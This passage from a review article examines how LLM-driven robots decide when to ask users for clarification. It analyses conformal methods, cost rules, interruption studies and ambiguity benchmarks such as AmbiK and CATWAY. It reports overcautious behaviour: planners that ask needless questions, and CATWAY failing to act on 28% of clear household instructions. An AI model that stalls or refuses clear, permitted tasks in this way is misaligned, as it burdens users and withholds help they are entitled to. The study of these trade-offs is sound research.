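The proof of KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly, which Ren and colleagues list among its limitations. Without that assumption, a task can fail in two ways:

1. The right action is missing from the prediction set. Calibration keeps the probability of this at or below ε.
2. The right action is in the set, but the robot asks and the person's answer leads it to a different one.

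The probability that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the robot asks in a share h of tasks and a share w of the answers are wrong, then

success rate ≥ 1 − ε − h × w

With ε = 0.15, KnowNo's kitchen help rate of 0.67 and a wrong-answer rate w of 0.05, the bound is 0.85 − 0.67 × 0.05, or about 0.82, about three percentage points lower than with no wrong answers. The bound doesn't require wrong answers to be independent of anything else, but w must be the error rate on the questions the robot actually asks, which are likely to be the hard ones.

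The size of w in practice is unclear. In Terashima and colleagues' test, exchanges failed to lead to the right object 11.5% of the time with the best questions and 20.6% of the time with the model's free questions. Some of these failures must have come from the model misreading a correct answer or marking the object imprecisely, but a robot could make the same mistakes. Replacing 5% with these figures lowers the bound to 0.77 and 0.71 respectively. Badly worded questions could therefore harm the user more than any adjustment of the threshold would help.

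People may also approve a wrong suggestion when they can't see what the robot sees. In the puzzle study, participants who could not see the board accepted more than half of the wrong moves when the messages expressed no doubt. Someone who answers a kitchen robot from the next room is in a similar position.

Wrong answers accumulate over longer tasks. By the same reasoning, the success rate is at least 1 − ε minus the average number of wrong answers per task. KnowNo asked about 1.7 questions per trial in the food-sorting test, so if 5% of the answers were wrong, the guaranteed success rate would fall from its 75% target to about 66%.

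A builder can compensate by calibrating to a higher target. If people get 5% of the answers wrong, calibrating a single-step robot to 90% guarantees 85%, because h can't exceed 1. But a higher target makes the robot ask more questions, which gives people more chances to answer wrongly. A robot that always asked would be right only as often as the people answering, so in this example the method can't guarantee more than 95%.

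### Weighing errors against questions

Conformal prediction sets a limit on errors and then accepts however many questions that requires. An older idea from decision theory is to put a price on both. Let p be the probability that the planner's top option is right, C the cost of an error and c the cost of a question. The robot asks when

(1 − p) × C > c

Suppose the top two options score 0.75 and 0.15. With a threshold of 0.21, only the first passes, so a conformal robot acts. The cost rule uses the chance that the first option is wrong, which is 0.25. If an error is as bad as ten questions, acting has an expected cost of 2.5 questions, so the robot asks. If an error is as bad as three questions, the expected cost is 0.75, so it acts.

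| Top two scores | Conformal rule (threshold 0.21) | Cost rule (error = 10 questions) | Cost rule (error = 3 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.03 | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| 0.75 and 0.15 | Acts | Asks | Acts |
| 0.70 and 0.22 | Asks | Asks | Acts |
| 0.44 and 0.41 | Asks | Asks | Asks |

The conformal rule treats the second and third rows differently because the runner-up crosses the threshold in only one of them, although the top option is about equally likely to be right in both. The cost rule depends only on how likely the top option is to be right.

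The two rules need different information. The cost rule needs scores that are accurate probabilities, and someone has to decide how bad an error is compared with a question. In the puzzle study, GPT-4.1's confidence averaged 0.97. If an error is ten times as bad as a question, the rule would rate acting at that confidence as only 0.3 times as bad as asking. But the model was right only 53% of the time, so acting was actually 4.7 times as bad, and the robot should have asked. The conformal rule can use scores that are badly off, but someone has to choose a target success rate and label examples that match the robot's future tasks.

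The cost rule is demanding, but it can treat some errors as worse than others. KnowNo counts a fire in the microwave and the wrong brand of cola as one failure each. Under the cost rule, a builder could rate a fire as 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, and the robot would then ask even if it were 99% sure that its action wouldn't start one.

Wrong answers also change the cost rule. If a share w of answers is wrong, asking costs c + w × C, so the robot should ask only when (1 − p − w) × C > c. A robot that is 96% sure should not ask someone who gets 5% of such questions wrong, however serious the error. If the error could start a fire, the robot would do better to find a safer plan.

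Weighing the burden of an interruption against that of an error also helps in choosing a conformal target. In the CoFineLLM tests, raising the target from 85% to 95% led to interruptions in about 25 more missions for each error avoided. The lower target suits anyone who would rather redo one mission than be interrupted in 25, which probably includes most people sorting coloured balls.

#### Pricing a sequence of questions

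Fang and colleagues' drone uses prices to plan several questions at once in its dialogue mode. The drone has to fly to a target past obstacles that it may or may not be able to cross, such as smoke or a net. The program finds the candidate paths and works out which obstacles would change the choice between them. It then chooses the set U of obstacles to ask about next by minimising

V(s) = min over U of [10 + |U| + expected V(s after the answers)]

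where s is what the drone knows so far. Each query costs 10 and each obstacle mentioned in it costs 1 more. V is zero once only one path remains possible.

Suppose a short cut is open only if the drone can pass both a fire and a net, with probabilities of 5% and 50%. Asking about both in one query costs 12. Asking about one obstacle costs 11, and the drone needs to ask about the other only if it can pass the first. Starting with the net costs 11 + 0.5 × 11 = 16.5 on average, while starting with the fire costs 11 + 0.05 × 11 = 11.55. The drone therefore asks about the fire first, because the answer has a 95% chance of ruling out the short cut.

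In physical tests with three spoken commands, the drone asked 1.3 questions on average, compared with 2.7 for a version that asked about every uncertainty. Both always succeeded, while a version that never asked succeeded with only one of the three commands. The formula penalizes questions but not errors. The drone keeps asking until a single path remains, even if the last two are almost equally good, and it assumes every answer is true.

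### Limiting errors and questions together

Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), a system by Lidard and colleagues, lets a user directly limit both errors and questions, for example to an error rate of at most 15% and questions in at most 30% of tasks.

RCIP scores each intention the person might have, then works out the best action for each. If several intentions lead to the same action, it adds up their scores. Suppose a robot is sorting a carrot and scores three possible intentions: 0.45 that one bin is for vegetables, 0.35 that the same bin is for farm produce, and 0.20 that another bin is for orange things. With a threshold of 0.21, the first two pass, but both put the carrot in the same bin, so the robot doesn't need to ask.

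Calibration works by trial and error on labelled tasks:

1. The program lists many possible settings. Each combines a threshold with a "temperature", a number that makes the scores more or less spread out. Lidard and colleagues used 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures.
2. For each setting it tries, the program counts how often the right action would be missing and how often the robot would ask in the 400 calibration tasks.
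3. It keeps a setting only if a statistical test shows that both true rates are below the user's limits. For a 15% limit on errors, the number of misses in 400 tasks has to be well below 60.
4. The user can choose any setting that remains. With 99% confidence, every one of them respects both limits on new tasks from the same source.

Sometimes no threshold can meet both the user's target for success and their limit on questions, because the planner is too weak. A question can turn at most one failed task into a success, so the share of tasks with a question must be at least the success rate with help minus the success rate without it. KnowNo's kitchen planner was right in 62% of cases without help and 87% with it, so it had to ask in at least 25% of cases, and it actually asked in 67%. No threshold could give this planner 85% success with questions in at most 20% of tasks. With RCIP, the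 user would learn this during calibration instead of after the robot missed one of the targets.

The limit on questions is looser in tasks with several steps. After a mistake it hasn't noticed, the robot may see scenes unlike those in the calibration set and could ask more often than expected. Lidard and colleagues therefore add the error limit to the question limit. If the error limit is 15%, the program has to calibrate the question limit at 15% to guarantee that the robot asks questions in at most 30% of tasks.

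The tests compared RCIP with KnowNo at nearly equal success rates. In the first, two vehicles had to cross a room through five narrow hallways, and the robot could ask which hallway the other driver had chosen. In the second, a robot had to find a person tidying a house and stay a safe distance away. The other two tests used physical arms to sort objects into bins.

| Test | Success without help | Success with RCIP | Help rate, RCIP | Help rate, KnowNo |
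|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallways (simulated) | 59% | 86% | 27% | 58% |
| Household navigation (simulated) | 61% | 86% | 0% | 58% |
| Sorting by category (one arm) | 58% | 76% | 87% | 98% |
| Sorting into bins (two arms) | 40% | 75% | 85% | 93% |

In the hallways, RCIP asked in exactly the minimum share of tasks, 86 − 59 = 27%, which would mean it wasted no questions. The household result is harder to believe, because help can't have raised success by 25 points if the robot never asked. The change in temperature may have altered which action scored highest, or the researchers may have counted questions differently in the two cases, so the simulated savings deserve some caution.

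The savings on the physical arms were much smaller, at 8 to 11 percentage points, and the robot still asked for help in most tasks. Lower-quality scores are the likely reason. In simulation, a model trained on 10,000 similar scenarios predicted the intentions, while the one-armed robot relied on a general vision-language model with no special training. RCIP lets the user limit the number of questions, but meeting a low limit requires a better predictor.

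### How people experience the questions

The help rate counts every question equally, whether the person is resting or carrying a hot pan. The researchers who calibrated these robots mostly did not measure the burden on people any more closely. Ren and colleagues simulated a person's tastes in the food test and assumed correct answers throughout. Lidard and colleagues simulated the people in both navigation tests and assumed that people can explain what they want. Yuan and colleagues measured the share of time a person spent controlling the robot, but counted a question as a single time step. A builder cannot use any of these figures to set c in the cost rule.

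Studies suggest that the effect of an interruption depends heavily on its timing. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) summarise a controlled experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a computer interrupted people in the middle of a task or at a natural break. People interrupted mid-task were slower, made more errors, and felt more annoyed and anxious. The paper also describes a study by Mannem and colleagues in which a robot asked its human teammates questions. The timing and content of the questions and the robot's distance from the person all affected how well people worked, and people gave lower usability ratings to robots that interrupted them.

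A question can also be easiest to answer in the middle of a task. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a robot sees through the user's smart glasses and asks about their belongings as they use them. While someone pours coffee, it might ask whose mug that is and what they usually drink from it. The person is already holding the mug, and no task is waiting for the answer. The robot can later fetch the right mug without asking.

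Hu and colleagues had 18 people tidy objects in a simulated home under three conditions. In one, the robot asked questions during the task; in another, it asked them afterwards; and in the third, the participants decided what to teach it. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the three. When the robot asked, people spent less effort working out what information it still lacked, and when it asked during the task, they had to recall less of what they had been doing. Eleven of the 18 ranked questions during the task first, although some participants said the questions interrupted them and some preferred to wait until they had finished.

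With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in workload. The questions were also meant to make the robot more useful later, and people may be less patient when a robot stops halfway through a job and won't continue until they answer. Still, the split in preferences suggests that a robot should let people choose when it asks.

Having control over the robot also seems to make people less anxious. In the button study, a robot waiter took orders and served food at a public event. In one version, customers could press a button on a tablet to signal a mistake, and the robot then worked out what had gone wrong and tried again. Average anxiety, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.1 without the button and 2.2 with it, although customers pressed it in only 8 of 50 trials. Without the button, people strongly agreed (4.5 out of 5) that they had wanted to correct the robot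 or give it further instructions.

The robot completed 55% of its tasks without the button and 86% with it, but the button explains only part of this rise. Eight tasks succeeded only because of the button, so without it the robot would have completed 35 of 50, or 70%. The remaining difference, between 55% and 70%, may be due to chance or to the different customers in the two versions. The anxiety scores are also uncertain because only 36 people in each version filled in the questionnaire.

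A button could still be useful on a calibrated robot, because a robot that is confidently wrong doesn't ask, and only the person can catch the mistake. But Terashima and colleagues found that some customers, especially children, did not press the button even when the robot had failed, and others did not notice the failure. The customers were watching the robot closely, which people at home usually won't be. A robot that took silence as approval would therefore overestimate how often it was right.

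## How realistic the tested ambiguity is

How often a robot should ask for help depends on how often people's instructions are ambiguous in practice. The help rates in most tests provide little evidence about this, because the researchers wrote the ambiguous instructions themselves, usually by making clear ones vaguer.

### How Ren and colleagues made instructions vague

For the simulated tabletop, Ren and colleagues used a program that filled in a template with a number, objects and a position to make a precise goal, such as putting two blocks to the left of the green bowl. The program then replaced a precise expression with a vague one.

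| Kind of ambiguity | Precise meaning | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | blue, green, yellow | "cyan" or "navy", "greenish" or "grass-colored", "orange" or "gold" |
| Attribute | block, bowl | "cube" or "box", "container" or "receptacle", or "thing" for either |
| Numeric | two or three | "a few", "a couple of", "some", "a handful of" |
| Spatial | left, right, in front or behind | "near", "close to", "beside", "next to" |
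| Spatial | left or right | "lateral to" |
| Spatial | in front or behind | "along the line of sight" |

Some of these substitutions create much more doubt than others. There is one bowl of each colour, so "the cyan bowl" can only sensibly mean the blue one. That tests vocabulary more than ambiguity, which may be why KnowNo asked in only 18% of the attribute tests. "The blue thing" could be a block or a bowl. The numeric phrases are odd because all four can stand for either two or three, so "a couple of blocks" apparently meant three blocks about as often as two. A planner that gave "a couple" its usual meaning would have been wrong about half the time.

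The physical robots received instructions from lists of sentence patterns. The two-armed robot's list had eight patterns, each with a slot for the object. GPT-4 wrote some of the less direct kitchen requests, such as one for "something with a kick", which could mean either a RedBull or jalapeño chips.

An advantage of this approach is that the researchers always know the right answer, because the tabletop program picks the goal before it makes the wording vague. They can generate hundreds of tasks that differ only in the kind of vagueness and see which kind a method handles badly. Calibration and test tasks also come from the same source, as the guarantee requires.

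The drawback is that a random draw determines what the vague words mean, and every meaning is equally likely. This largely fixes how often the robot has to ask. Suppose the best guess about a vague instruction is right with probability p, and nothing in the scene improves on it. A robot that asks in a share h of cases and guesses in the rest succeeds in h + (1 − h) × p of them. To reach a success rate of s, it must therefore ask in at least this share of cases:

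h = (s − p) / (1 − p)

When "near" can mean any of four equally likely directions, a guess is right 25% of the time, so a robot with an 85% success target has to ask at least 80% of the time. For "lateral to", which has two possible directions, the minimum is 70%. KnowNo asked in 69% of the spatial tests, which is about the minimum the design allows. In a household where "next to" means "in front of" 85% of the time, a robot that had learned this could meet the same target without asking.

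### What the templates leave out

People often give instructions that rely on a shared past. *OntoPlan* (2026) describes a planner for a house with several floors, and its tests include ten ambiguous instructions that are closer to ordinary speech. In one, a person asks for "the new juice we bought yesterday" when there are two juices in different rooms. In another, a person asks for the vase that Anna gave them to be taken to "my bedroom", and the house has four bedrooms. The system completed the vase task when a person answered its questions directly, but not when it received a fixed automatic reply. A housemate would not have needed to ask in either case, and a robot that remembered the household's past might not need to either.

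An earlier request can be enough to clarify an ambiguous one. After "Bring me the ceramic cup", "Put the cup on the kitchen table" would clearly mean the ceramic cup, however many cups there were. KnowNo's tests contain no earlier requests of this kind.

People also use words such as "that", whose meaning depends on the situation. In *Take That for Me* (2025), the robot first tries to identify the object from cues beyond the words, and a language model writes a question only if this fails. KnowNo's kitchen robot gets only a text list of objects and a sentence, so it can't use where a person looks or points.

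The scenes are small too. KnowNo's kitchen counter holds three objects, so a planner that proposes four actions can cover most of the likely ones. With twenty objects, the right action is more likely to be missing from those four.

Newer tests have only partly moved away from this design. *SG-CoT* (2026) still creates its underspecified instructions from the pattern "Place [VAGUE] over the [TARGET PLACE]". *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) reports results for a kitchen robot and a tabletop, settings with the same names as KnowNo's. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) moves further from the design by using a large set of ambiguous commands about three-dimensional scenes instead of lists of objects. This introduces perception errors, because reasoning about an instruction doesn't help if the system has failed to detect one of the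 two bowls.

### AmbiK's pairs of kitchen tasks

*AmbiK* has more varied instructions than KnowNo's and gives each ambiguous task a clear twin. The dataset contains 1,000 such pairs, all in text. The researchers built it in five steps:

1. They listed more than 750 foods and kitchen items and grouped similar ones, such as different kinds of yogurt.
2. They drew groups at random for each of 1,000 kitchens and took at least three items from each group. Every kitchen also has the same seven fixtures, including a microwave and a tea kettle.
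3. Mistral, a language model, wrote clear tasks for these kitchens, and the researchers selected the best ones.
4. ChatGPT rewrote each task to make it ambiguous, in three different ways, and added a clarifying question with its answer.
5. People chose the most natural of the three versions and corrected it where necessary. The three annotators agreed in over 95% of cases.

The average kitchen contains about 23 objects, and the average plan has more than seven actions. The three kinds of ambiguity differ in what resolves them:

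| What resolves the ambiguity | Share of pairs | Clear version | Ambiguous version | Should the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's preference | 42% | Put the honey in the glass food storage container | Put the honey in the food storage container | Always |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Crack two chicken eggs into the blender | Crack two eggs into the blender | Usually not |
| Safety rules | 15.5% | Boil water in the tea kettle for black tea | Heat up some water for black tea | Usually not |

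The annotators' guidelines suggest distinguishing preferences from other kinds of ambiguity by considering whether a person would ask a stranger the same question. Most people making a salad for a stranger would not ask whether to wash the vegetables, so a robot shouldn't either. A robot that behaved exactly as the researchers want would ask in about 420 of the 2,000 tasks, or 21%. KnowNo's categories, such as spatial and numeric, do not show which cases call for a question.

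The instructions are still artificial. A language model made them ambiguous on request, typically by deleting a word or two from a clear sentence. The share of each ambiguity type doesn't indicate how common that type is in real kitchens, either. Good safety versions were hard to collect, so the researchers told annotators to choose an acceptable one over the other two types. Each task also stands alone, so "Put the cup on the kitchen table" counts as ambiguous in any kitchen with several cups, regardless of what the person has just said. Every ambiguous task has a single correct reading, which excludes requests such as "Bring me something sweet."

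Some of the preferences may not matter to anyone. In one pair, the robot has to pour coffee into "a mug" when there is a ceramic one and a glass one, and the correct response in AmbiK is to ask which. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) reused 171 of AmbiK's roughly 420 preference pairs and left out those where the choice was between interchangeable tableware, since a sensible assistant would pick one without asking. Derner also checked 80 of the other AmbiK tasks without seeing their labels, and disagreed with the intended action for 6 of 40 clear tasks and 4 of 40 ambiguous ones. One person's judgement doesn't prove the labels wrong, but a robot could score badly on such tasks and still behave sensibly.

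### Results on AmbiK

The researchers tested three conformal methods with a target of 80%, using 100 tasks for calibration and 800 for testing. The methods were KnowNo; LAP, which lowers the scores of impossible actions; and LofreeCP, which needs no token probabilities because it scores answers partly by how often the model repeats them. The researchers also tested two simple baselines from KnowNo's own tests: Binary, in which the model labels its single proposed action "Certain" or "Uncertain", and No Help, which never asks.

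The table uses three of the paper's measures. The help rate is the share of tasks where the prediction set holds more than one option. Intent coverage is the share of required keywords, such as "glass", that appear in the set. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the ambiguous version received a larger set than the clear one. For Binary, it gives the share in which only the ambiguous version was labelled "Uncertain".

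| Method | Model | Help rate, clear | Help rate, preference | Coverage, clear | Coverage, preference | Told the pair apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% | 16% |
| KnowNo | Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 36% | 17% | 40% |
| LAP | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| LAP | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 8% | 29% | 13% | 40% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 20% |
| LofreeCP | Llama 3 8B | 75% | 77% | 44% | 29% | 44% |
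| Binary | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 69% | 33% | 3% |
| Binary | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 62% | 0% |

No Help scored zero throughout. The researchers also measured how closely each conformal method's sets matched the objects a person might hesitate between, and no method reached 20%.

The most informative result is that no method asked for help much more often on preference tasks than on clear ones, even though the methods are meant to ask about preferences. With Llama 2, LofreeCP asked about practically every task, clear or not. If these figures are right, the methods do not detect ambiguity in AmbiK's tasks.

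But there are several reasons to doubt the figures. GPT-4's single action under Binary covered 69% of the keywords in clear tasks, while its prediction sets under KnowNo covered only 9%. If the sets had usually contained the model's top-ranked action, the two percentages would have been much closer, so many of the sets were probably empty. KnowNo asks for help when the set is empty, but AmbiK's help rate counts an empty set as not asking, so a robot recorded as never asking may have needed help most of the time.

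The last column is further evidence of this. If no set held more than one option, the ambiguous version could have the larger set only when the clear version's set was empty. The paper's definition excludes that case, so the score would be 0%, but KnowNo with GPT-4 scored 16%. According to the paper's text, only LofreeCP passed 10% on this measure, which also contradicts the table.

Coverage is also far below the 80% target. If the calibration and test tasks are alike, this shouldn't happen even with useless scores. One likely cause is that the prompt offered only four options and left out "an option not listed here", so no threshold could help when the model failed to propose the right action. The test also counted keywords, which is not the same as checking whether the set contains the right action. Because the test did not reproduce the conditions that KnowNo's guarantee requires, the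 low figures don't refute the guarantee.

The baselines also have problems. Binary and No Help use the same prompt to generate their single action, so it is hard to see how Binary could cover 69% of the keywords and No Help none. Binary's results suggest that the model's top answer was often right, yet the researchers conclude from No Help's zeros that the top answer is not enough. Binary's help rate of zero with Llama 2 also looks wrong, because in 17% of pairs the model labelled the ambiguous version "Uncertain" but not the other version.

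The researchers' version of KnowNo did better on KnowNo's own 300 kitchen tasks than on AmbiK. With GPT-3.5, it succeeded in 79% of the kitchen tasks and asked for help in 85%, close to the original results. This suggests that AmbiK's longer and more varied tasks are harder for the method, at least as the researchers implemented it. Their version of LAP succeeded in only 17% of the same kitchen tasks. Mullen and Manocha had compared methods at a success rate of 70% on KnowNo's tasks, so the new version of LAP probably differed from theirs in some important way.

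The researchers mainly conclude that token probabilities are probably a poor measure of a model's uncertainty. One reason they give is that GPT models assign almost all the probability to their top option, which fits GPT-4.1's overconfidence in the puzzle study. The other is that Binary, which doesn't use token probabilities, had the best coverage in most cases. This is weaker evidence, since Binary differs from KnowNo in much more than the source of its scores. LofreeCP doesn't use token probabilities either, and it was no better at asking about the right tasks.

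### Newer models

AmbiK tested models that are now several generations old. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from 2023, and the two Llama models have only seven and eight billion parameters.

Derner tested more recent models on the 171 selected pairs, mixed with infeasible and unsafe instructions from other sources. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, all among the smaller and cheaper models in their families, and each was tested with and without a short reasoning step. For every instruction, the robot could act, ask or refuse. The penalty was 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one, and 1 for asking about a clear one.

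Derner's system, CATWAY, prompts the model ten times to classify the instruction as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It then prompts the model to rate the degree of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and combines all the answers into four probabilities. It takes whichever action has the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or ambiguous, and p is the probability that it is clear. Acting then has an expected penalty of 5 × (1 − p) and asking has an expected penalty of p, so the robot acts only if p is above 5/6.

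| Household test | Asked, all instructions | Acted on clear instructions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply told to choose | 23% | 92% | 0.83 |
| CATWAY | 29% | 72% | 0.28 |

About 20% of the 441 test instructions were ambiguous. CATWAY avoided the serious mistakes, but it failed to act on 28% of the clear instructions. If it asked about all of those instead of refusing some, they account for roughly 40% of its questions. Newer models still ask needless questions, although a builder who penalized questions more heavily would get fewer of them.

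In the same test, all ten repeated answers agreed for 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model, so counting matching answers rarely indicated partial doubt. In two of the six set-ups, a version of the system that relied on this count alone never acted on a clear instruction.

CATWAY's results seem to depend heavily on how the instructions were written. In two other settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the instructions to fit written definitions, and Derner checked them. CATWAY's average cost there was 0.05, less than a fifth of the household figure, even though these settings were new to it. The mix of instructions also differed, but tasks written to match a definition are probably easier to classify than tasks adapted from several older datasets. Real speech is presumably harder than either.

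*LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) combines several language-model evaluators, each checking for one type of ambiguity, within a conformal framework. With Gemma 3 12B, it classified instructions as ambiguous or clear with 82.5% accuracy. How good that is depends on the share of instructions that are ambiguous. If only one in ten were, a robot that treated every instruction as clear and never asked for help would be 90% accurate.

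### Questions people ask of their own accord

Conversations in which one person carries out another's instructions offer a more natural test. *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) distinguishes datasets by how the questions arose. In TEACh, where two people work together in a simulated home, the person following instructions asks whenever they feel the need. For DialFRED, a much larger dataset, crowdworkers invented both a question and its answer for a situation they weren't in. Such questions give little evidence of when a person doing the task would have asked, though they may sound right. The same is true of AmbiK's questions, which ChatGPT wrote.

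TEACh and DialFRED include some ambiguous tasks, but *AmbiK* points out that their annotations are not detailed enough to test whether a method detects ambiguity, so neither can simply replace AmbiK.

Madureira and Schlangen studied CoDraw, a dataset of about 9,900 games in which one player describes a picture and the other rebuilds it from clip art without seeing it. The players rebuilding the pictures made about 8,000 requests for clarification, most of them yes-or-no questions. The requests concerned, from most to least frequent, the relations between objects, positions in the scene, which person was meant, direction, size, and which object was meant. Choosing between objects, the main problem in AmbiK and in the two-bowls example, came last. A drawing game naturally produces questions about position, so the order would be different in a kitchen, but the CoDraw results are still a reason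 not to treat "which bowl?" as the typical question.

Learning from people when to ask has also proved hard. An earlier model trained on CoDraw predicted which turns contained a request with an average precision of 0.34, compared with about 0.11 for random guessing. Madureira and Schlangen tried a stronger design in which the model also learned the game's actions, expecting that having to act would help it learn when to ask. This helped only a little. The models learned what to ask about better than when to ask.

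The same paper reports that such requests make up about 4% of turns in spontaneous conversation and 11% in instruction-following, figures that researchers often cite. These come from earlier studies, and the CoDraw data, at 11.3%, match the higher one. They are shares of turns, and a CoDraw game has about seven turns, so 11% works out to roughly 0.8 requests per game. The figures also count only the questions people ask, and people resolve many vague instructions from context or simply guess. They suggest that a helpful listener asks fairly rarely, but they don't show what share of household instructions is ambiguous.

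### When most instructions are clear

The share of instructions that are ambiguous determines how many of a robot's questions are useful. Researchers disagree on that share even for KnowNo's kitchen tasks. *AmbiK* counts 170 of the 300 tasks as ambiguous, or 57%. Liang and colleagues labeled 68.5% of a sample of 200 as ambiguous. Only three of the seven instruction types, or 43%, leave out something the person would need to supply. All three figures are far higher than one would expect in most homes.

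Suppose a robot asks about 95% of ambiguous instructions and 20% of clear ones. If a share π of instructions is ambiguous, the share of its questions that are unnecessary is

0.20 × (1 − π) / (0.95 × π + 0.20 × (1 − π))

| Ambiguous instructions | Instructions that lead to a question | Unnecessary questions |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 63% | 14% |
| 25% | 39% | 39% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 65% |
| 4% | 23% | 83% |

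The robot recognises ambiguity equally well in every row. About one question in seven (14%) is unnecessary in a test like KnowNo's, compared with about two in three in a home where one instruction in ten is ambiguous. To keep the share at 14% in that home, the robot would have to ask about fewer than 2% of clear instructions.

These rates are invented, but Liang and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation with measured rates. On the original kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked for help with 48% of the clear instructions and 83% of the ambiguous ones, so 21% of its questions were unnecessary. Introspective planning asked for help with 3% of the clear instructions and 87% of the ambiguous ones. If only 10% of instructions were ambiguous and these rates stayed the same, 84% of KnowNo's questions would be unnecessary, compared with 25% for introspective planning. The difference between the two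 methods therefore matters much more in an ordinary home than you would expect from their overall help rates of 72% and 60.5%.

Recalibrating for the new mix would probably reduce the waste, because the right action scores higher when most instructions are clear, and the threshold rises with it. But the robot could then ask too few questions. If 10% of instructions are ambiguous and the robot gets every clear one right, it can meet an 85% target by guessing at every ambiguous instruction and never asking for help. The user would have to set the target above 90% for the guarantee to require the robot to get any ambiguous instructions right.
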